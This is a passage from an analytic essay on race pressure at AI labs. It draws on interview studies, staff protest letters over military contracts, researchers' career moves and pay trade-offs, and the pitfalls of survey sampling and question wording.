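The pressure starts with executives reacting to a rival. Struckman and Kupiec recount press reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "a race starts today" when the company put a chatbot into its search engine. Google's management declared a "code red", shifted the company's attention to AI projects and set up a fast-track review to release products sooner. In this case, competition directly affected how much time was available to check a product.

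Investors add to the pressure. A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that researchers worry about superintelligence while their employers worry about raising another $20 billion every year. To raise it, the labs have to show growing revenue, which makes holding back a finished model expensive. The responsible-AI staff in Ali and colleagues' study described company leaders setting launch dates to beat investors' expectations.

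Product managers are then given the launch date, and they decide how a team spends its time and money. Responsible-AI staff usually had no authority to demand changes, so they had to persuade these managers. One staff member, whom the paper calls Sam, said nobody was antagonistic, and she found that teams liked her suggestions but told her they had to get to launch. Teams also tended to consult responsible-AI staff late, often after training the model, when even a good suggestion meant a delay. Some managers may not have known whom to consult. Ali's team contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

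Performance metrics give employees a personal stake in meeting the company's deadlines. Many technology companies choose a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or the number of monthly users, and give each team smaller targets that contribute to it. Promotions depend partly on those targets. An engineer who delays a launch to fix a problem may miss her target for the quarter, and if the fix works, nobody sees the harm it prevented.

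The metrics also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to slow down. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw strong enough evidence. When other staff offered engineers tools for checking whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people, the engineers asked what score they needed to pass, and often there was no answer. Someone once told Dave, who worked on user safety, that everything would change if a chief executive made ethics one of the North Star metrics.

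In the end, an individual employee has to decide whether to object. Dave had started the work on AI ethics at his company. He left partly because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he spoke up. Several participants thought speaking up was riskier for women and people from ethnic minorities. Frequent reorganisations, which gave James three bosses in three months, made objecting even harder because staff relied on personal relationships to get anything changed.

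Suppose the lab where Nadia's former classmate works announces a launch on Monday. By Wednesday, Nadia's chief executive has brought her company's launch forward, and on Friday her product manager tells the team that it has one week for testing. Nadia's targets for the quarter include the launch. She could ask for the other two weeks back, but she would need to show that the model was dangerous, and the testing was meant to find that out. If she were then asked in a survey whether rival labs put pressure on her, she might honestly answer that the pressure came from her manager. A survey of lab staff could easily underestimate race pressure in this way unless it included questions about who set their deadlines and why.

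This account is weakest where it links the deadline to the rival. Participants in Ali's study talked mainly about investors, launches and targets, and the paper barely mentions competitors. Companies with no close rival also set deadlines and reward growth. If every lab agreed to slow down, executives would have less reason to bring launches forward, but Nadia would still have quarterly targets.

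A few of Ali's participants worked at companies that had changed their procedure to require teams to assess a product's likely impact at the start and get a committee's approval for sensitive uses. Under that rule, Nadia wouldn't have to choose between her promotion and her doubts, at least for the products it covered.

### What an interview can establish

If Sam's account is accurate, at least one product team at a large company set aside ethical concerns because it was short of time. That would be enough to show that this happens, even if the researchers had interviewed only Sam. Her account also shows how it happens. Reviewers were arriving after the model was trained, so earlier reviews might help. A survey finding that, say, 60 percent of staff feel rushed would not reveal this.

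Interviews are much worse at showing how common something is. Over 125 of the people Ali's team contacted didn't take part, which could bias the results in either direction. People with grievances may have been the most eager to talk, but those under the most pressure may have declined for fear of breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Even among those who took part, four refused to be recorded.

Field and colleagues report that participants in 12 of their 25 transcripts raised the advantage a lab would lose by sharing its best models. This count doesn't show how common the view is among AI researchers, because the participants weren't a random sample and the 13 who didn't bring it up may have agreed with it. Only one researcher decided which themes the transcripts contained, so it is unknown whether a second reader would also have counted 12.

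People can also be wrong about their own company. Ali's team interviewed a director at a large technology company who said that ethical problems rarely surfaced there because the company was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer, or he may not have heard about the problems. Someone who interviewed only directors would have formed a very different picture of the industry.

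### Rival companies, rival countries and careers

Participants raised rival companies most readily. No question in Field and colleagues mentioned competitors, but one asked whether companies would release an AI that speeds up AI research or keep it to themselves, which naturally brings competition to mind. The same question suggested making money as a possible use, so participants' remarks about money were partly prompted.

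Their answers also show that rivalry can discourage a lab from releasing a model. In the 12 transcripts that discussed competitive advantage, interviewees gave it as a reason to keep a powerful model inside the company, since releasing it would help competitors do their own research. Interviewees in ten transcripts gave financial pressure as a reason to release it. A lab could respond to both pressures by selling a weaker version and using the stronger one itself. The race would then be fastest out of public view, so counting product launches would be a poor way to measure it.

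Signatories of the pause letter were mostly sympathetic to the companies. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting researcher, told Struckman and Kupiec that competition, and not only over money, explained the pace of development. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought companies feared that the winner would take everything. He considered a pause unlikely partly because they didn't trust each other to stop. The written questionnaire had no question about competition, but the letter describes labs as locked in an "out-of-control race", so everyone who had read it had already seen the idea.

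The signatories wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and few signed because they expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious, which would help an executive who wanted to slow down but feared looking weak to investors. The number of signatures, more than 50,000, is therefore a poor measure of how many people thought a six-month pause was the right policy.

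Rival countries came up much less. Isola worried that governments would adapt AI models for war and start an arms race, but he described this as a danger of AI, not as a reason to build it faster. Field and colleagues asked an optional question about an international treaty to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously, which gave participants a chance to raise fears about China. The objections they report are about verification and enforcement, and nobody they quote says American labs had to hurry because of China. When participants talked about governments stepping in, they often meant their own. For example, a researcher at a frontier lab predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself.

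In the same paper, a professor from China said that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". That is one person's impression, but it fits Jun, the imaginary engineer in Hangzhou who took his job for the pay, better than it fits a national campaign to build AGI first.

Other questions did not isolate fear of foreign rivals as well. Nearly everyone who answered Schuett and colleagues' item on espionage wanted labs to protect themselves against it, but the item covered "state-sponsored or industrial" spying, so it combined rival countries with rival companies. In Gates's interviews, the standard introduction to advanced AI listed competition between nations as one of the things driving progress, so anyone who mentioned it afterwards may have been repeating the interviewer.

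All this is weak evidence that fear of another country has little effect on the daily work of most researchers. It is weaker evidence about executives, who talk to governments and raise money. Participants in six of the transcripts in Field's study also mentioned keeping models secret to stop their capabilities from spreading, and some of them may have had China in mind.

Ali's study has the most detail on career pressure, partly because the interviewers told participants that they wanted to hear about obstacles inside companies. Participants were therefore bound to talk about colleagues and managers, but they raised the particular obstacles themselves, such as promotions that depend on launch targets. The main evidence for the prestige motive is a remark to Struckman and Kupiec by Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive. He doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to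 deliver AGI would let ethicists get in the way. He was describing other people's ambitions, and nobody in these studies admitted to seeking prestige themselves.

Colleagues also influence what people feel able to say. A doctoral student quoted by Field and colleagues said that academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a frontier lab said that people at universities couldn't raise the subject without fear of losing funding, while lab leaders encouraged such discussions. Another lab researcher was impressed by how openly the leaders talked about the dangers.

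That seems to contradict Ali's participants, who found it risky to speak up. The companies may have been different, but the two groups were also describing different kinds of speech. A lab researcher can say over lunch that AI might one day escape human control without asking anyone to act soon, but if she says that a particular model needs two more weeks of testing, she is asking her colleagues to miss a target. A lab could sincerely encourage general talk about AI's dangers and still make it risky to ask for a delay.

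Gates's interviews suggest a similar gap between what researchers think and what they work on. Gates asked participants what motivated them only in the early interviews, and just 22 people answered. Gates also asked whether they might work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, but almost all of those said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific problem or some incentive. Others felt that it wasn't their problem or that they had the wrong skills. *Interviews* reports that in a follow-up five to six months later, 51 percent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

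## What researchers and staff have done

Gates had only the participants' own accounts of what they did differently at work after their interviews. Staff letters, resignations, job offers and pay data are more direct evidence of what people did, but mostly don't explain why. They also contain much more about military work and pay than about race pressure inside a lab.

### Project Maven

Google was the Pentagon's partner in Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to help choose targets. The news site Gizmodo revealed the company's role in March 2018 (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). In April, employees sent an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to adopt a public policy that neither Google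 nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Software Ethics Casebook, *April 2018 Open Letter*).

More than 4,000 people signed, according to Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*. They made up just under 6 percent of the 70,000 employees that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had at the time, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*. About a dozen people resigned in May.

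Google then decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This fell short of the letter's demands, since Google didn't cancel the contract outright and "warfare technology" covers much more than weapons. But Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, credits the staff with making the company wary of defence work in general, and the timing makes that plausible.

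Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, about seven years after making it. In spring 2026, the company agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

Most people at Google neither signed the letter nor resigned, but that doesn't mean they all supported the contract. Some of CSET's respondents said they would quietly avoid a project, which leaves no public record.

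### Staff letters from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, workers at DeepMind, Google's AI division, wrote a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. Nearly 200 people signed it, Time reported, or about 5 percent of DeepMind's staff, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. DeepMind had pledged never to work on military technology, but Google's Cloud business was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to governments and militaries. Google dropped the weapons pledge nine months after the letter.

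Several letters followed in 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini. The Decoder notes that Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

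Staff at both companies also signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It called on their leaders to stand together and refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and on killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Lee (2026) reported an early count of 176 signatories from Google and 47 from OpenAI. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* later reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. By March the total was nearly 900.

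The letter's signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". This kind of race pressure depends on what each company expects the other to do. If Google's leaders expect OpenAI to accept the Pentagon's terms, they will think refusing would lose Google the contract without changing what the military can do. Signatures from both companies could weaken that expectation a little by showing each company that people at the other wanted to refuse. But the signatories couldn't commit their employers to anything, and OpenAI soon signed a deal allowing "all lawful use".

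The deal caused more dissent among OpenAI's staff, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's work on hardware and robotics, had left over the controversy. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff can claim some of the credit for that, but there is no good way to separate their influence from the customers'.

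In April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google went ahead with a military deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called its terms "shameful".

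| Letter | Signatories | Approximate share of staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Maven, April 2018 | Over 4,000 | 6% of Alphabet | Google let the contract end and pledged not to build AI weapons |
| DeepMind staff, May 2024 | Nearly 200 | 5% of DeepMind | Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025 |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | 573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI, at one count | 0.3% of Google, probably under 5% of OpenAI | Both companies signed Pentagon deals, and OpenAI said it would renegotiate parts of its own |
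| Google staff on classified work, April 2026 | About 600, later about 1,000 | 0.5% of Google | Google signed the deal |

The shares for 2026 use Lee's figures of about 187,000 employees at Google and thousands at OpenAI. I would not conclude from these shares that opposition at Google collapsed after 2018.

Many of Google's 187,000 employees have nothing to do with AI. If half of the thousand signatories worked at DeepMind, and DeepMind still had about 4,000 people, about 12 percent of its staff signed. A DeepMind researcher also told Nolan that many staff didn't know about the deal or the letter, because Google had never clearly announced that it was negotiating.

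Protest has become harder as well. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thinks layoffs have weakened the staff's position. In 2026, Google's leaders could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, the situation the joint letter had warned about.

DeepMind staff have since turned to a union. Fortune (2026) reported in May that 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid that aims to end the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military. The vote excluded staff who hadn't joined the union, so it is weak evidence of opinion across DeepMind.

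The two letters also made different demands. The Maven letter rejected war as a business, while the 2026 joint letter asked for two specific limits that would still have allowed a lot of military work. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China could consistently sign the 2026 letter.

### Engineers who objected, refused or left

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they had done about them. They recruited through Twitter, message boards, a programming site's blog and a developer meetup. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents.

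Military use was the most common concern, raised by 17 respondents, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Five of the 17 had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones. Most were afraid that their work would injure or kill people, though one wondered about "indirectly contributing to the ills of imperialism". The paper doesn't describe anyone who worried that a rival company or country might get ahead, but respondents were unlikely to mention that when asked about ethics.

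Some engineers resisted without telling anyone. One, whose employer wanted a system for getting round spam filters, deliberately wrote a poor one. Others asked for a different project, which was easier for senior people at companies with plenty of other work. One respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to work on military software. Another engineer refused to do a rushed update to hospital software because he thought it would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered the update.

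Quitting or refusing work had mixed results. One man thought his departure had probably doomed the project, since he was the only competent developer on it. Another turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and concluded that it would have been more ethical to take the job and do it badly.

Many people found it easier to refuse a job offer than to leave a job. One engineer moved to another state because defence contracts were so common where he lived. Such refusals matter for any study of frontier labs, because a lab could have very few dissenters if the people with the strongest objections never applied.

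Widder and colleagues warn that their results can't show how common any of this is, because people with concerns chose to take part. Only one interviewee worked at a large technology company. A survey of 421 developers by scholars in Oslo is broader but rougher. According to IT Brew (2026), over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position.

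### The price of freedom to publish

Turning down money for something is better evidence of wanting it than saying so in a survey. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern used this idea to estimate how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to pursue and publish their own research.

Comparing the salaries of scientists who can publish with those of scientists who can't can be misleading, because employers that allow publishing may also attract better scientists, who would earn more anywhere. Stern instead compared several job offers made to the same scientist before she accepted one, so differences in ability can't explain why one offer had a lower salary than another.

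In simplified form, the pay in offer *j* to scientist *i* is

pay*ᵢⱼ* = *aᵢ* + *b* × freedom*ᵢⱼ* + other differences*ᵢⱼ*

where *aᵢ* is everything about the scientist that employers pay for, and freedom is 1 if the job allows independent research and publishing and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting one of her offers from another removes *aᵢ*, which nobody can measure well. What remains is *b*, the difference in pay that goes with the freedom, plus whatever else distinguishes the jobs.

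Take two invented scientists with three offers each. Amara is the more sought-after of the two.

| Scientist | Free to publish | Salary offered |
|---|---|---|
| Amara | No | $200,000 |
| Amara | Yes | $180,000 |
| Amara | Yes | $180,000 |
| Tom | No | $120,000 |
| Tom | No | $120,000 |
| Tom | Yes | $100,000 |

Each researcher would earn $20,000 less in a job that allowed publishing. The three offers with freedom to publish still average more than the three without it, about $153,300 compared with $146,700, but only because Amara, who gets higher offers, received most of the ones that include it.

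Stern applied the method to postdoctoral biologists and found that offers with more scientific freedom paid less. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

Employers deduct $20,000 for the freedom to publish, but that figure only sets a limit on what the freedom is worth to either scientist. If Tom takes the $100,000 job and the offers are otherwise alike, publishing is worth at least $20,000 a year to him. If Amara takes the $200,000 job, publishing is worth less than $20,000 a year to her, though it could still be worth $15,000. The method also doesn't show whether Tom wants to publish for the recognition or for some other reason.

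Scientists also vary a great deal in how much they value publishing over pay. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about the trade-off between publishing and higher pay, and found that only some were unwilling to give up publishing. The candidates were stating their preferences before they had entered the job market.

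The same approach could test some of the claims AI companies make about their staff. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. If they turned down higher pay for otherwise similar jobs at labs without that practice, then the practice was worth at least the difference in pay to them.

### From universities to companies

Many AI academics have made a choice like the one in Stern's study, and most have chosen higher pay. Akcigit and colleagues followed 42,000 AI researchers for two decades by linking publications to US employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. After moving to industry permanently, researchers published 65 percent fewer papers a year and registered far more patents. Their earnings rose by 63 percent relative to those of similar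 researchers who changed jobs within academia.

In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, particularly to the major technology companies, and that their research tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. The same group had earlier found that citations rose at first and then declined the longer a researcher stayed in industry.

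A machine-learning researcher who moves to Google can get more money, more computing power and harder problems at once, so it's impossible to tell from the move which of these she wanted. These moves are therefore not evidence that the new PhDs who put research interests above salary in CSET's survey were insincere.

The fall in publications is just as ambiguous, because a researcher whose best result is a trade secret looks much like one who has run out of ideas in this data. If companies hold back their most valuable findings and let staff publish the rest, the published work will seem less novel even when the research is as good as before.

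Highly cited scholars were the most likely to leave academia for companies, even though they had the most academic recognition to lose. Either they care less about recognition from other academics than they seem to, or they expected to get as much of it at a company.

There is little evidence here about geopolitical motives, since most of these researchers moved from one American employer to another. A suggestive exception is that the US-born share of AI researchers in industry fell by 5.5 percentage points, and a rise in researchers from China accounts for 3.8 points of that. American companies have increasingly relied on people born in the country they say they are racing. Those researchers' birthplace evidently didn't determine whom they work for, though they could still want the United States to win.

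### Insincere words or limited choices

Suppose Nadia tells a surveyor she would quit if her lab sold its model for use in autonomous weapons. The lab later does so, and she stays. One explanation is that she never meant it and said what sounded decent.

Another possibility is that quitting would cost her more than she had imagined. If her employer granted her $2 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years, she would lose $1.5 million by leaving after one year. By the reasoning in Stern's study, her staying shows only that quitting was worth less than $1.5 million to her. She might readily have given up $100,000 to quit, while someone who never meant to quit wouldn't have given up anything. Observers can't tell the two women apart because both stayed.

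The two explanations make different predictions. If people hold back because of what they could lose, those with savings, permanent residence and other job offers should object more often. Some of the accounts Widder's team collected fit this. Respondents said that savings, or having no debts or dependants, had made it easier to act, and one interviewee no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Another said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie a worker's stay in the United States to a job, may have to find a new employer very quickly or leave the country. Others feared bad references, and a director told one interviewee that her career in the aid sector was pretty much over.

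 These accounts are not neutral, of course, because "I couldn't afford to" is a more comfortable explanation than "I didn't care enough".

Anonymous signatures also suggest this. On 28 July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had withheld their names, even though OpenAI's chief scientist had signed under his. If people hesitate to put their names to a statement that their own leaders support, they probably hesitate more over one that attacks a contract. Far more OpenAI employees signed this statement (330) than the joint letter on military use (93 at the later count), although the letter had been open for only a short time at that count.

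The lack of alternatives also matters. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms from the Pentagon, and only Anthropic had refused. Anthropic was the one obvious option for an engineer who wanted to keep training frontier models without accepting those terms, but it might not have had a job for her.

The cost of leaving is a much weaker excuse for the most sought-after researchers. Someone who earns tens of millions of dollars and could join any rival within a week can afford to leave. If such a person calls the race reckless but keeps working at full speed, either they are less concerned than they sound or they have some other reason to stay.

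For military work, the gap between what people say and what they do is probably smaller than it looks. Survey respondents mostly said they would avoid a project or raise concerns rather than resign, and engineers in Widder's study describe doing that. The gap is harder to explain away for people who say AI could kill everyone but still help build it.

### Joining a lab to make it safer

Some of those people would say there is no gap, because a worried person ought to take the job. They argue that the lab will build powerful AI whether or not they work there, so their choice only affects whether it has worried people on staff. They say that from inside they can test unreleased models, develop safety methods on the systems that matter, and argue against a bad decision before the company makes it.

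The argument depends on who would otherwise get the job. If a lab will hire ten safety researchers anyway, and Nadia's friend takes one of the places, the good she does is the difference between her work and what the person she displaced would have done. That difference could be large if she is unusually skilled or unusually willing to object, but it is very small if the other applicant was just as good. The same reasoning applies to any harm she does, since a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it easier to sell and so speed up the race.

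One of Widder's interviewees shows that staff can influence a project from inside. He was a machine-learning researcher who feared that a project to identify people from their faces would lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small for the original plan and persuaded them to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. An outside critic could hardly have done this. But presenting an ethical concern as a staffing problem works only when the safer option also takes fewer resources, and the responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often found that the safer option did not.

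Another of Widder's interviewees considered working his way up into leadership, but thought he would have to compromise his ideals "quite heavily" to get there. A researcher who joins a lab to improve safety faces the same difficulty, and staying is also always in her financial interest. She can find a reason to stay after each disappointment, because there is always another model whose release she might improve.

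Fortune (2024) reported on safety researchers leaving OpenAI, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he was disappointed but not surprised when the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill meant to put guardrails on the most powerful models. Departures like these are evidence that at least some of the people who said they joined for safety were sincere. They are also evidence against the argument that working at a lab is the best way to make it safer, since people who joined for that reason stopped believing it after seeing the lab from inside.

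## How sampling and wording change the answers

Staff letters and surveys show only the views of people who signed or answered. Survey respondents may also answer differently if the surveyor changes a few words or if they think their employer might see the results. Surveyors can measure some of these errors and reduce others.

### What a low response rate guarantees

Suppose a surveyor invites 1,000 researchers and 150 answer, the same 15 percent response rate that AI Impacts got in 2023. If 90 of the 150 say yes to a question, the surveyor reports 60 percent. But the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9 percent, if the other 850 would all have said no, to 94 percent, if they would all have said yes.

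In general, if a share *r* of the people invited answer, and a share *p* of those say yes, the true share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these limits is 1 − *r*, or 85 percentage points in this example, however many people the surveyor invites. Inviting 100,000 people would reduce the error due to chance but leave the limits at 9 and 94 percent.

For CSET's question about working on Pentagon projects, which 140 of about 4,000 people answered, the limits are roughly 1 and 98 percent. The dispute over the London survey's response rate matters less than it seems, because the limits are wide at either rate. Of the survey's respondents, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Among everyone invited, the share who thought so could be anywhere from 7 to 99 percent at the 7.6 percent response rate that O'Donovan and colleagues report, and from 4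 to 99 percent at the lower rate.

People who ignore a survey almost never all agree, so the truth is very unlikely to be near either limit. It's more useful to ask how much they would have to differ from the people who answered to change the conclusion. In the first example, 60 percent of those who answered said yes, and the majority disappears if 48 percent of those who didn't answer would have said yes. That 12-point gap is quite plausible if the question is about overwork and the busiest people had no time for the survey. It's less plausible if the question has little to do with why people answer surveys.

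### Weighting and comparisons with nonrespondents

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey and 589 who didn't, to see which groups were underrepresented. People in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, women were 66 percent as likely, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

Weighting can correct for differences like these. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 invited researchers work in industry. If they respond at 61 percent of the average rate, about 27 of them answer, along with 123 academics. If 20 of the 27 and 49 of the 123 report race pressure, the raw result is 46 percent. Industry researchers make up 30 percent of those invited but only 18 percent of those who answer, so the surveyor counts each of their answers about 1.7 times and each academic answer a little less than once. This raises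 the result to 50 percent.

Weighting works only if the 27 industry researchers who answered resemble the 273 who didn't. If they answered because they had an unusually quiet month, weighting gives extra influence to the people under the least pressure. The weighted figure is still probably better than the raw one, but it can be badly wrong without any sign of the error in the data.

AI Impacts also checked whether people with a special interest in the subject had distorted its results. Among respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. A survey about the race could run the same check on respondents who say they rarely think about China, but this check can't show whether other people stayed away because they were afraid to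 answer.

Asking people why they declined a survey has not revealed much. In 2024, AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link to explain why, and about a dozen people out of tens of thousands used it. As a better test, AI Impacts suggests offering some people much more than the usual $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently. For frontier lab staff, the payment might have to be very large.

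### Small groups

Even if everyone answered, a small sample would leave a good deal to chance. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* say yes, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 50 percent of 100 lab staff give an answer, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. With 25 staff, the number in Schuett and colleagues' survey, it would be about 20 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 400 staff. Comparisons between companies are less precise. If 50 of the 100 staff work at OpenAI and 50 at Anthropic, a difference of up to about 20 points between the two could easily be due to chance.

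Even a large survey of researchers can include few lab staff. If 4 percent of AI Impacts' 2,778 respondents worked at frontier labs, that would be 111 people. But only 675 respondents, chosen at random, answered the question about the speed of progress, so about 27 of them would be lab staff.

The formula also assumes a random sample. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The team found many participants through contacts and recommendations, so the range the formula would give for the true share, about 60 to 90 percent, does not apply. The team also reports that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs, but only 11 participants were current or former lab staff, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

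People who compare many small groups in a survey will also find differences that are due only to chance. If the groups in twenty comparisons all hold the same views, about one comparison will still look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

### Wording effects among experts

AI Impacts randomly assigned its survey respondents to different wordings of the same question. Although these respondents work with probabilities all day, their answers often depended on the wording.

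The clearest example is the forecast of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half the respondents gave the number of years until this had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being possible. The other half gave the chance that it would be possible within 10, 20 or 40 years. Both formats describe the same belief, but Grace and colleagues found that the 50 percent point was 17 years away for respondents given the first format and 34 years away for those given the second.

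The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so it's hard to see what work would be left for people between those dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap doesn't come from the statistics used to combine the forecasts. In the raw answers, the median chance of full automation within 20 years was 30 percent for tasks and 2 percent for occupations.

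Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well, and they don't know what causes it. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents answered the question about occupations after considering when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have reminded them of the difficulties. Some may also have thought that "tasks" left out physical work. Part of the gap may therefore reflect real differences between the questions, but an expert forecast can still depend heavily on a choice of question that most readers wouldn't notice.

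In a third experiment, some respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. These answers are inconsistent, because the second event is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely. Mentioning a particular cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

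Wording doesn't always matter. When Grace's team added work on bias in AI to the examples of safety research, respondents gave safety research about the same priority as before.

Journalists and researchers then choose which result to repeat. Adamczewski finds that the forecast for tasks has been reported far more widely than the one for occupations. He recommends combining the two, which gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

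Forecasts from different surveys are also hard to compare when the surveys define human-level AI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey that defined it as doing over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. That standard is easier to meet than one that covers every task, so an earlier forecast in that survey wouldn't necessarily mean that its respondents were more optimistic.

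Survey organisers can also misreport the answers they collect. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts, asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), the institute reported the answers as the probabilities that experts gave each outcome. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute later corrected the wording. A report on the AI race could make the same mistake by presenting lab staff's guesses about their colleagues as the colleagues' own views.

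None of these experiments was about the race. But wording could probably affect answers about whether a lab should "slow down" even more than it affects forecasts, because the question is less precise.

### An arms-race experiment

Polls of the American public suggest that wording might affect answers about the race itself. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. But TIME's *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China, Poll Shows* reports that a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing ahead to compete with China without domestic regulation. These results are compatible, since a person can want both to lead and to have rules, but a newspaper could cite either as the public's view of the race. The polls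 also had different respondents, so the wording may not explain all the difference.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a proper experiment on the subject in a survey of the American public, published in 2019 and described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article, chosen at random from three:

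- The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a national security official.
- Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. The "even if" clauses are useful because nearly anyone can support cooperation that requires no concessions.

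On average, respondents weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers on the two were almost unrelated. A survey that asked only about military investment would have made the public look more hawkish than it was. The article quoting Musk had the only clear effect, reducing support for military investment. GovAI puts the reduction at 27 percent, though the survey's executive summary calls it slight.

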